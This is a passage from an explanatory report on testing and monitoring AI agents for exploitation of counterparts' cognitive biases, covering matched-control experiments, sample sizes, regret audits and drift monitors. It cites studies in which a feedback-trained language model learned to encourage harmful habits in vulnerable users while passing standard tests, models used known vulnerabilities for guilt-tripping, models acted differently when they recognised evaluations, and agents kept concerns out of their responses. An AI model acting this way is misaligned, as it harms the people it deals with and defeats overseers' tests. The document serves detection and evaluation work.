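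In a Nash equilibrium, no player is making a mistake that others can exploit. But the theorem doesn't rule out exploitation of a counterpart that lacks these abilities. Agents that reach an equilibrium with each other would use the same abilities to exploit a counterpart whose bias persists. For example, a seller with these abilities would learn that a buyer accepts every contract and would settle on the risky version.

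Kang also distinguishes agents that plan ahead from agents that predict only the opponent's next move. Agents of the second kind can reach an equilibrium of the stage game but generally can't sustain outcomes that depend on future rewards. Like the short-sighted Q-learner in Rare Disasters, they would not offer the bait.

### The missing test with rare events

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a language model learns to exploit another player's neglect of rare events. The experiments above examined other weaknesses, such as credulity, readiness to concede and failure to retaliate. Most also used models well behind the best now available, and the November 2026 prisoner's dilemma study used a 14-billion-parameter model chosen because researchers can inspect its internal workings.

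The results for the unconditional cooperator don't transfer easily to rare events. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model earned 2 extra points as soon as it defected, and ten rounds of history were enough to reveal a player who always cooperates. In Rare Disasters, LEFT brings a benefit only later, if at all. The counterpart's bias also shows only in how it behaves around disasters, which happen on average once in ten rounds. A ten-round window would contain no disaster about 35% of the time.

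A language model playing the agent could, like a person, choose LEFT without trying to exploit its counterpart, simply because the model itself neglects the rare disaster. The models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment had that bias, so a tester would have to check whether the model still chose LEFT when the counterpart weighted the disaster correctly.

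## Testing an agent before it is deployed

A tester can find out why an agent plays LEFT in Rare Disasters by giving it two simulated counterparts that differ only in the bias and checking whether it plays differently against them. The agent's score can't show the reason, because almost any opponent profits from a counterpart who keeps coming in.

### The procedure

1. Choose one bias and one benchmark for harm before running anything. For neglect of rare disasters, the benchmark could be what the counterpart would get by staying out.
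2. Build a simulated counterpart with the bias, and a matched control, which is the same program with the bias removed.
3. Train one copy of the agent against the biased counterpart and another against the control, for the same number of rounds.
4. Freeze both copies so that they stop learning, and have each one play both counterparts.
5. Compare the agent's choices, its payoffs and the counterpart's payoffs across the four combinations.

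Removing the bias from a small-sample learner means changing one step. The biased version recalls five rounds and averages the payoffs that occurred in them. The control also recalls five rounds, but counts every recalled LEFT as −5.5, the true average payoff for LEFT. Both versions have the same memory and make the same occasional random mistakes.

If a language model learns from its prompt, the tester can save the record of play from the learning phase and start every test game from a copy of it, since this kind of learning produces no new weights to freeze. The model will still adapt during the test game, so its first few choices are the best evidence of what it had already learned.

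Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some "gameable" users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice, although it had not been told to look for vulnerable users. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were about the same as before training, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

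That experiment compared how one trained model behaved with two kinds of user. The full test also needs a copy of the model trained without the bias. The original model, which had behaved well with nearly everyone, is a rough substitute for that copy.

### What the four combinations show

This example reuses the invented payoffs for Rare Disasters and the biased counterpart, who enters 75% of the time after LEFT and 25% after RIGHT. The control enters only by mistake, in 10% of rounds. The LEFT rates below are also invented, and the average payoffs per round follow from them.

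| Agent trained against | Agent tested against | LEFT | Agent's payoff | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | 65% | 0.6 | −3.1 |
| Biased | Control | 45% | −4.7 | −0.5 |
| Control | Biased | 45% | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Control | Control | 45% | −4.7 | −0.5 |

The bottom row is the baseline, an agent that has never encountered the bias. It still plays LEFT 45% of the time, perhaps by mistake or because it gives some weight to the other player's payoff. Against the biased counterpart, it plays exactly as before and has not learned to exploit the bias, but it earns 4.5 points more because the counterpart enters more often.

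The agent trained against the bias earns another 0.8 by luring. It goes back to playing LEFT 45% of the time against the control, so it hasn't just learned a general habit of playing LEFT. A tester who compared only the 0.6 in the top row with the −4.7 in the bottom row would attribute 5.3 points to exploitation, which is 4.5 too many.

The counterpart loses 3.1 a round to the luring agent, which is worse than staying out, so by that benchmark it is being exploited. But it would have lost 2.5 a round to an agent that had learned nothing about it, so the luring itself adds about 0.6 to the loss.

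Other results would have different explanations. Each cell gives the LEFT rate against the biased counterpart, then against the control.

| Agent trained against the bias | Agent trained against the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, 45% | 45%, 45% | It learned to lure, and does so only when the bias is present |
| 65%, 65% | 45%, 45% | It learned to lure from the bias, and now lures everyone |
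| 65%, 45% | 65%, 45% | It can recognise the bias during play without having trained against it |
| 65%, 65% | 65%, 65% | It plays LEFT for reasons unrelated to the bias |

Leaving out part of the test can hide exploitation. If the tester trained only one copy, against the biased counterpart, they couldn't distinguish an agent that had learned to lure everyone from one that ignores the bias. If they trained both copies but tested them only against the biased counterpart, they would miss an agent that recognises the bias during play.

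A high payoff against one counterpart may not show general skill. The language models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, for example, beat one simple scripted bot at rock-paper-scissors and lost to another.

### How many episodes to run

Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a LEFT rate of 65% from one of 45%. We calculated the sample sizes here using the standard error for comparing two independent averages in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. An episode is one complete game, started from scratch.

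Take a single yes-or-no observation from each episode, such as whether the agent plays LEFT in round 40. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of episodes needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2275+0.2475)}{0.04} \approx 93.$$

An observed difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, the test has an 80% chance of finding a significant result. The four combinations take 372 episodes in total. Distinguishing 55% from 45% would take about 390 episodes per condition.

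Two games of 60 rounds contain 120 choices, so it's tempting to think that two games are enough. But choices within a game are not independent. An agent that settles on LEFT in round 10 will probably still be playing it in round 50, and those 40 choices may amount to one decision. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

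$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of rounds per episode and $\rho$ is the correlation between rounds in the same episode. The tester needs this many times more rounds than if they were independent. For 60-round episodes, and using every round, the requirement becomes:

| Correlation between rounds | Design effect | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 11 |
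| 0.3 | 18.7 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 36.4 | 57 |
| 1 | 60 | 93 |

The tester rarely knows the correlation in advance. Planning for 93 episodes is safe because that is enough even if the agent makes the same choice in every round of a game. *GYROval* also notes that the usual corrected standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 independent groups, so 11 episodes would be risky even if the correlation were low.

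If the correlation between rounds in the same episode is 0.3 and the tester treats every round as independent, the standard error will be 4.3 times too small. When there is no real difference, the test will still report one about 65% of the time. Adding episodes doesn't help, because the standard error stays too small by the same factor. Miller found a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks, where the correct standard error was up to three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

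The formula relies on a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The tester can use 93 for planning and then analyse the results with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "biased" and "control" among the episodes thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is free software for running permutation tests, resampling whole groups of related observations and estimating sample sizes by simulation.

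The comparison can be made more precise by using the same random draws in both conditions, so that disasters occur in the same rounds. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.3, about 65 pairs of episodes would be enough.

Running more episodes with one trained copy only shows what that copy does. To claim that training against the bias tends to produce luring, the tester needs to do several training runs against each counterpart and count each run as one observation.

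### Choosing the counterparts and the training time

Simulated counterparts are the practical choice for most of the test because they can play thousands of games and, unlike people, can have a bias removed. Training against real people can also be unethical, and Williams and colleagues cited this, along with cost, as a reason for using simulated users. A smaller, low-stakes trial can then check whether the result carries over to people, using paired lotteries in place of a matched control.

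It is best to test one bias at a time, because if a counterpart has three biases and the control has none, the tester can't tell which one the agent exploited. Testing several biases also increases the chance of a false alarm. With five biases, a standard correction called Holm's method requires the strongest result to be significant at the 1% level, which raises the number of episodes needed from 93 to about 139. Blum and Dutz describe several simple biased players that a tester could program, including one that always picks the action with the highest average payoff so far.

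A final version of the test could draw the counterpart's bias at random from a list and check whether the agent identifies it. Blum and Dutz's prediction method suggests the agent could do this quickly when the counterpart follows a fixed rule. The agent predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, and after a mistake it discards every rule that was wrong, which is at least half of them. If it knows the payoffs, it can identify one rule out of 16 with at most four mistakes. Randomness in the counterpart's choices makes this much slower.

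The tester also has to decide whether to tell the agent about the bias. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), language models tried to persuade simulated people whose vulnerabilities were either visible to the models or hidden from them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could see the vulnerabilities, its average score rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping. This is evidence that a model will use a weakness it knows about, but not that it will discover one. Testing the agent both with and without telling it about the bias shows whether it fails to discover the bias or fails to exploit it.

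Williams and colleagues trained until the reward stopped rising, then tested the version with the highest reward, as a company probably would. Their conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. If an agent fails to learn a delayed strategy such as luring, the training method may be too weak, and a better one might succeed.

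### Strength against one opponent and weakness against others

The four combinations involve only two counterparts. Playing the agent against a wider range of opponents can show how specialised it has become. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) did this for two-player Texas hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They built models of seven poker programs and calculated an approximate best response to each. They then played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium player.

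The table shows the results for strategies aimed at A60, a program with large weaknesses. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against all eight | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 56 | 0 |

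The best response wins heavily against A60 but loses to every other opponent. The restricted Nash response is a compromise, computed by assuming that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ in each hand and otherwise plays as well as possible against the agent. At $p=0$ it is an equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ to limit the strategy's exploitability, which is how far its payoff could fall below the equilibrium value $v$ against the worst possible opponent:

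$$\text{ex}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the agent's strategy, $\tau$ is the opponent's, and $u$ is the agent's average payoff. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found that a more cautious strategy, with $p$ set to 0.5, captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability against one opponent in a smaller poker game.

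An agent that wins heavily against the biased counterpart and loses to most others has probably specialised in the bias. But an agent can also exploit the bias without doing badly against other opponents. The restricted Nash response, for example, exploited A60 while losing very little to anyone. These figures come from zero-sum games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the approach to games where both players can gain, as does Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, which uses a safety margin that the agent sets.

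In this research, "safe" exploitation protects the agent, not its counterpart. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed how an agent can exploit an opponent while keeping its expected total at or above what equilibrium play guarantees. As Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, the agent keeps a running total of "gifts", the amounts that the opponent's mistakes have given it beyond the equilibrium value. It plays an exploiting strategy only if that total covers the most it could lose. For example, an agent with 3 points of gifts can risk a strategy that might lose 2. If it does lose 2, it has 1 left and must return to equilibrium play until it has collected more.

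In rock-paper-scissors, every move averages zero against an opponent who randomises evenly, so the game has no "gifts" (moves that lose on average against such an opponent). Any agent that exploits a habit in this game therefore takes a risk.

A short test could miss an agent like this, because the agent plays an equilibrium strategy until it has collected enough gifts. Li and Huang's agent also starts with equilibrium play, and in their 800-hand games it first considers a change after hand 40, so a 40-hand test would show only equilibrium play. Test games should last at least as long as the agent's dealings with one customer after deployment, including any earlier dealings it remembers.

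### How the test can mislead

An agent trained against a simulated person may learn to exploit errors in the simulation, which may be one reason the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues did worse with real people. Building the simulation from more varied data can help. To collect their data, Johanson and colleagues had each program play an opponent that called and raised at random, because this produced a wider range of situations than having the program play itself. A tester modelling customers could similarly randomize the offers.

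Even small errors in the simulation matter. Two of the poker programs differed only in how long their designers had run the same calculation, yet the best response to one earned 75 against the other, while the response built for that other program earned 106. Testing the agent against a second simulation, fitted by a different method, is a useful check. If luring helps the agent only against the first simulation, the agent has probably found a flaw in that simulation.

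The control may also differ from the biased counterpart in ways other than the bias. Williams and colleagues' descriptions of gameable users hinted that the users were gullible or dependent, so the model could have been responding to the hints. It still targeted these users when the hints were removed. In Rare Disasters, the control also enters less often, so reciprocity could again be mistaken for exploitation. A second control can rule this out by entering as often as the biased counterpart, but at random times, whatever the agent does. An agent can't lure this control into entering more often, but one that returns favours would still play LEFT as often as it does against the biased counterpart.

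Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, warn against adjusting a test until the bad behaviour appears and only then adding a control. They studied unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models, and their early tests often found none. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of a game, with 20 episodes of each, and the agent's true LEFT rate is 45% in all of them. The highest rate among the 20 will be about 65% by chance. If the tester keeps that version and then runs a control, the control will come out near 45%, and the gap will look like exploitation. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by judging each adjustment on randomly chosen conditions and models. The tester should also discard the episodes used for tuning and run both the game and its control again.

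Järviniemi and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose, but they caution that the models may have missed the subtle clues. A tester who finds no exploitation also can't be sure the agent noticed the counterpart's bias, but can ask it after the game to predict the counterpart's next move. If it can't, it may not have noticed the bias.

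Finally, the agent may recognise that it is in a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier reading a model's internal states could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, stresses that whether models act on this is a separate question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

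If an agent behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, it would show the same low LEFT rate in all four combinations and pass. Its suspicion could also create a misleading difference in LEFT rates if one counterpart seemed more artificial than the other. Järviniemi and colleagues found that changing the details of a scenario changed how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested. The tester should therefore count such mentions separately for each combination, make the game look like the agent's ordinary work, and compare the results with logs from real use.

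## Detecting exploitation in a deployed system

Logs from real use avoid the problem of an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test, but they lack a matched control. An operator can see how the agent treated a careless customer, but not how it would have treated the same customer if they had been careful. Each signal an operator can compute covers only part of the definition of exploitation, so an alarm justifies investigation but does not prove exploitation.

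| Signal | What the log has to contain | What the signal bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart's losses | Every deal, its result and, if possible, its odds | Whether the counterpart is worse off |
| Regret | All moves, and enough to estimate what other moves would have paid | Whether the counterpart is worse off |
| Drift in a model of the counterpart | Each counterpart's choices and rewards, in order | Whether the counterpart's behaviour has changed |
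| The agent's moves | All moves, grouped by counterpart | Whether the agent's play depends on the bias |
| The agent's written reasoning | The full text, including reasoning the counterpart never sees | Whether the agent's play depends on the bias |

### The counterpart's losses

If the losses are rare and large, they take a long time to show. The lottery in Rare Disasters pays 5 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise. It loses 5.5 a round on average, with a standard deviation of 31.5. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, needs about

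$$n = \left[\frac{(1.645+0.84)\times 31.5}{5.5}\right]^2 \approx 200$$

accepted rounds. This and the other figures under this heading are original calculations. (After 130 rounds, the figure given earlier, the average loss reaches two standard errors, but that gives only about an even chance of detection.) An operator who knows that 5 and −100 are the only possible results can do better by counting disasters. The lottery breaks even at one disaster in 21 rounds, and about 150 rounds are enough to distinguish that from one in 10.

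A monitor that checks only recent rounds will often miss the exploitation. In 12% of 20-round windows, no disaster occurs and the counterpart is 100 points ahead. In another 27%, exactly one disaster occurs and the counterpart loses only 5 points in total. A monitor that averaged the last five rounds would have the same bias as a counterpart who recalls five rounds. Its window would contain only gains 59% of the time, which is also how often that counterpart accepts the deal.

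An operator who knows the odds can avoid this by using expected payoffs, counting each accepted deal as −5.5 from the start instead of waiting for a disaster. In the contract game, the risky contract loses the buyer 1 a month on average, with a standard deviation of 13, so detecting the loss from results alone would take about 1,060 contracts, or 88 years for one buyer.

Pooling 1,000 buyers would cut this to just over a month if their losses were independent. They may not be, because a flood or a market crash hits many buyers at once. If the correlation between buyers' losses in the same month is 0.01, the design effect is 11, so the operator needs about a year of data.

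Checking only whether buyers lose money misses the seller who gives careless buyers the risky contract just 40% of the time, because those buyers still come out slightly ahead. Detecting this seller requires comparing careless buyers with careful ones. False alarms come from bad products, more skilful opponents and luck. Luck becomes a serious problem when the operator runs many tests. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, and testing 1,000 customers individually produces about 50 false alarms each time.

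### Regret estimated from logs

Regret is simple to calculate for a buyer who can only accept or refuse, because refusing always has a payoff of 0. With more choices, a buyer can have low external regret while repeatedly making a mistake that shows up in swap regret.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less, and charges that buyer 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. These assumptions give the following profits:

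| Seller 1's prices | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| As logged: 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for the rest | 0.178 |
| The best single price for everyone, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for the rest | 0.191 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, about 0.52 for the rest | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned more than Seller 1's actual prices did, so its external regret is slightly below zero. But it could have earned 0.019 more per buyer by charging 0.52 whenever it charged 0.66, which swap regret detects. External regret misses this because Seller 1's profit from recognising low-value buyers offset what it lost by not competing for the others. External regret failed in the same way in the game with Top and Bottom.

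Private information isn't necessary for this failure. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that one seller can lead a mean-based learner into charging high prices for a constant share of the game, while both sellers' external regret vanishes. Both sellers also earn more than they would in any equilibrium of the stage game, at the buyers' expense, so an operator who checked only whether the manipulated seller had lost money would miss the harm.

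Both papers propose an audit based on swap regret. It needs three things from each round: the price, the resulting sales, and the probability with which the algorithm chose each possible price. The probabilities let the auditor estimate what other prices would have sold. If the algorithm had a 10% chance of choosing 0.60, chose it and sold one unit, the auditor records ten sales at 0.60 for that round and none at any other price. Each entry is wildly wrong, but the errors cancel out over many rounds. Write $\hat{x}_t(p)$ for these estimated sales and $c$ for the seller's cost, so that the estimated profit at price $p$ in round $t$ is $\hat{g}_t(p) = (p-c)\,\hat{x}_t(p)$. If the algorithm chose price $p$ with probability $\pi_t(p)$, its estimated swap regret per round is

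$$\hat{R}(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\left(\max_{q} \sum_{t} \pi_t(p)\,\hat{g}_t(q) \;-\; \sum_{t} \pi_t(p)\,\hat{g}_t(p)\right).$$

For each price $p$, the formula finds the replacement $q$ that would have raised profit the most. It then adds up the gains across all prices. The auditor adds a margin of error to this total and compares the result with a threshold.

The original audit works only if the algorithm tries every price from time to time, which is a problem when one of the "prices" is a contract that harms customers. The 2025 version drops this requirement by assuming the worst about untried prices, which is that each would have sold as much as the next lower price the algorithm did try. When the probabilities of choosing each price are missing, it substitutes the share of rounds at each price within a time window, which works well if the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly.

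Even so, the audit needs a lot of data. If the highest price is 1 and the regret threshold is 0.05, the papers' proofs guarantee that about 406,000 rounds are enough for two prices that each have a probability of at least 25%. For ten prices that each have a probability of at least 5%, the figure is about 290 million. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues consider the method more suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions.

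The audit was designed to test sellers suspected of collusion. An operator looking for exploitation would instead apply it to the counterpart's choices. Low swap regret in those choices is reassuring, because it limits the agent to about its Stackelberg value in a long two-player game. High swap regret shows only that the counterpart keeps making a mistake it could correct, which the agent may not have caused.

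Regret is also misleading when players cooperate, because it is calculated as if the other player's moves would stay the same. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, two players who always cooperate each have a regret of 2 per round. Neither is exploiting the other, and defecting would probably have ended the cooperation.

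The agent's own regret can also help detect exploitation. In Rare Disasters, LEFT always earns the agent less than RIGHT in the current round. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that, if the gap in rewards is large enough, a learner with no swap regret stops playing such dominated actions. It also shows that a learner with no external regret may not stop. An agent that keeps choosing LEFT is therefore making a mistake, being generous or giving up reward now for something it expects later. But this check would miss the agent that switched from Top to Bottom, because playing Top lost it no reward while the counterpart was playing Left.

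### When the counterpart's payoffs are unknown

Operators rarely know exactly what a deal is worth to a customer. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) shows how to estimate this value and the customer's regret together. Suppose that, per 1,000 searches, a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks for an extra $3, and a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $5. If a click is worth between 25 and 30 cents to the advertiser, neither change would have increased its profit, so the bidding is consistent with no regret. If a click is worth 50 cents, the advertiser should have bid higher, and its regret is $2 per 1,000 searches.

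In general, let $v$ be the value of a click, and let $\Delta P$ and $\Delta C$ be the changes in clicks and cost from switching to another bid $b'$. The regret $\epsilon$ has to satisfy

$$\epsilon \ge v\,\Delta P(b') - \Delta C(b') \quad \text{for every } b'.$$

Each alternative bid rules out some combinations of value and regret. Hartline's review describes the remaining combinations as a region bounded by straight lines, and the regret at its lowest point is the smallest that could explain the bids.

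Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, all of which changed their bids frequently. In a typical account, almost 30% of the listings had practically no regret. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that bidders were still learning how to bid on these listings. An alarm triggered by any noticeable regret would have flagged most listings in an ordinary week.

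Regret estimation has been used on real commercial data. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) estimated values and regret for frequent bidders in six markets, and Hartline, Long and Zhang mention a 2022 test for noncompetitive bidding that its developers applied to real procurement auctions. But none of these studies looked for an agent that exploits a bias, and no published study appears to have used any of the methods in this section for that purpose on a deployed system.

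Using them that way is difficult because the estimate is whatever value makes the buyer look most sensible. A careless buyer who accepts every risky contract loses 1 a month, but has no regret if the operator assumes the contract's convenience is worth 1 a month to the buyer. The operator can't tell from logs of acceptances whether the buyer values the convenience or neglects the rare loss. Choices involving rare gains can help, since someone who neglects rare events will also turn down good bets that offer a small chance of a large gain.

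Hartline and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with two Q-learning sellers. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, well above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows the cost and passes if the auditor considers 0.3 plausible. This comparison leaves out the margin of error. If the sellers explored the 19 prices evenly, the audit's formula gives a margin of around 150, so no seller could have passed the full test.

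Asking for the payoffs is not a complete solution, because players can gain by misreporting them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider two firms that each tell a learning agent their production cost and let it decide how much to produce. The true cost is 0.5 for both. A firm that declares 0.375 instead raises its profit from 1/36 to 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent cuts back. If both firms misreport strategically, they end up declaring 0.4 and earning 1/50 each. An operator who took the declared costs from the log would calculate regret for the wrong game.

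It is safer to establish a plausible range for the payoffs from sources other than the log and repeat the calculation across that range. An experimenter can also check the estimates by assigning the values in a small experiment and testing whether the method recovers them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested the approach on bids in experimental auctions, searching the values from 1 to 60 for the one that minimised each bidder's regret.

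### Drift in a model of the counterpart

An operator can also watch for changes in the user. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer et al., 2026) proposes fitting a small recurrent neural network to each user's choices and checking whether the fitted network moves outside the normal range. The network has only four hidden units, so researchers can examine how it behaves, which is hard with the larger learner models that others have used to train adversaries.

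The protocol tracks one number per user, the fixed point $L^*$. This is the value at which the network's log-odds of choosing a particular option settle when the user keeps picking the same option and getting no reward. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses similarly small networks to study human choices.

In a task with two options, George and colleagues found that the fixed point $L^*$ after unrewarded choices of one option was −0.24 (a probability of 44%) without an adversary and +1.11 (75%) with one. In a task where people had to hold back a key press when they saw a certain symbol, the fixed point for that symbol rose from −2.81 (6%) to +1.32 (79%). The proposed audit computes the fixed point from the two-option task for every user and flags those outside the range found in unmanipulated users.

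These shifts probably exaggerate the change in behaviour. The tasks match two of those used by Dezfouli and colleagues, whose adversary caused only about two extra errors per person in the key-press task. The symbol was rare in that task, whereas a fixed point describes an endless run of the same event.

*Attractor Inversion* has two published abstracts, which share most of their numbers but differ on how much of human decision-making the adversary alters. According to one, adversaries change the "entire attractor landscape". In the other, George and colleagues conclude that adversaries change only specific parts of it. In the two-option task, the fixed points after unrewarded choices moved significantly, while those after rewarded choices did not (p = 0.396). The narrower claim fits these numbers better, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that nothing moved. The narrower claim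 also suggests that a monitor that tracks only unrewarded choices could miss an agent that alters some other part of behaviour.

Neither abstract gives the number of participants, the amount of data needed per user or a false-alarm rate, and neither reports a trial on a deployed system. Whether the method is usable could depend on the false-alarm rate. Suppose an agent manipulates 1% of 100,000 users, and the monitor flags 80% of those users and 5% of the others. It would flag 800 users correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so only about 14% of the flagged users would have been manipulated.

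George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicts that person's susceptibility (correlation −0.60, slope −0.86). If susceptibility means how far the fixed point moved, as the units suggest, this is weaker evidence than it seems. The movement is the final value minus the starting value, so the slope would be −1 even if the final values were unrelated to the starting values.

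Drift may also have an innocent cause. Someone whose favourite option has been giving high rewards has good reason to stay with it after one failure, and $L^*$ will rise even if nobody is steering that person. The reference group should therefore include people who received similar total rewards at random times. Otherwise the monitor may be detecting only a change in rewards.

### The agent's moves

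The most direct evidence that the agent's play depends on a bias is that it treats biased and unbiased counterparts differently. The operator can use choices each customer made before meeting the agent to score how much they neglect rare losses, then compare how often high and low scorers get the risky contract. Timing may also be evidence. If the agent tends to propose its largest deals about three rounds after a disaster, when people are least wary, that pattern would be hard to explain by the product alone.

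Customers who like risk may ask for risky contracts, which would look the same in the log as exploitation. To distinguish the two, the operator can hide the customer's history from the agent in a small random share of cases. If careless and careful customers then get the same offers, the agent had been using the history. If the difference remains, it probably comes from the customers' requests or from something else the agent can still see. This test is easier to justify than random pricing because no customer gets a worse offer on purpose.

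In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers can also compare an agent's moves with a known exploitative strategy. An extortionate strategy forces the relationship

$$S_A - P = \chi\,(S_C - P), \quad \chi > 1,$$

where $S_A$ and $S_C$ are the average payoffs of agent and counterpart and $P$ is the payoff for mutual defection. With $\chi = 2$, the agent gains twice as much as the counterpart relative to mutual defection. One such strategy, Extort-2, cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being the only one to cooperate, 1/3 after being the only one to defect, and 0 after mutual defection.

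*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) estimates these four probabilities from a log and measures their distance from the nearest strategy that enforces such a relationship. In a 20-round example, Extort-2's observed rates were 2 out of 2, 1 out of 5, 3 out of 8 and 0 out of 4. These estimates are rough, but the paper's formula gives a $\chi$ of 1.9 and a distance of only 0.04, compared with a distance of 1.24 for an unconditional cooperator.

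False alarms are likely near the boundary. Tit-for-tat has a distance of exactly 0 and a $\chi$ of exactly 1, so a small error in one estimated probability can make it look like mild extortion. Two of the four probabilities can't be estimated when the counterpart always cooperates, which makes it the most exploitable kind, because the log contains no rounds in which it defected. Knight and colleagues fill these gaps with the agent's overall cooperation rate.

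Researchers applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies, with 2,000 rounds per match. Extort-2 won most of its matches but came 200th by average score, because it was often stuck in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones, although their developers had trained them only to maximise their score, not to extort. Averaged over all opponents, these strategies looked far from extortionate, so an operator has to run the calculation separately for each type of counterpart.

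*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* classified human players in a similar way. Players whose moves counted as extortionate earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for others in the same role. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Part of the gap between extortioners and their partners comes from the classification, which required the extortioner to cooperate less than the partner.

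In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. It was about 94% accurate on simulated play in which 5% of moves were random errors. They then used it to label the play of language models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

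That accuracy applies only to players who were using one of the four strategies. The network has no label for an agent that exploits weak opponents and cooperates with strong ones, and would probably give it different labels in different games. Huynh and colleagues set aside games in which the network's confidence was below 90%, and those may include the most unusual play. Their games also lasted only ten rounds, and always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift produce identical logs as long as both players cooperate.

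### What the agent writes

A language model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether it is exploiting a bias when its moves alone do not. If the agent writes that a customer ignores rare losses and then offers them the risky contract, the operator has good evidence that the offer depended on the bias.

The absence of a stated concern is much weaker evidence. In *ScamWorld* (2026), language-model agents used simulated websites, some of which were trying to defraud them. The analysis includes 220 cases in which an agent, near the end, raised a specific concern about a site, went ahead anyway, and sent a response with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its responses, so a monitor that read only the responses would have missed about three-quarters of these warnings.

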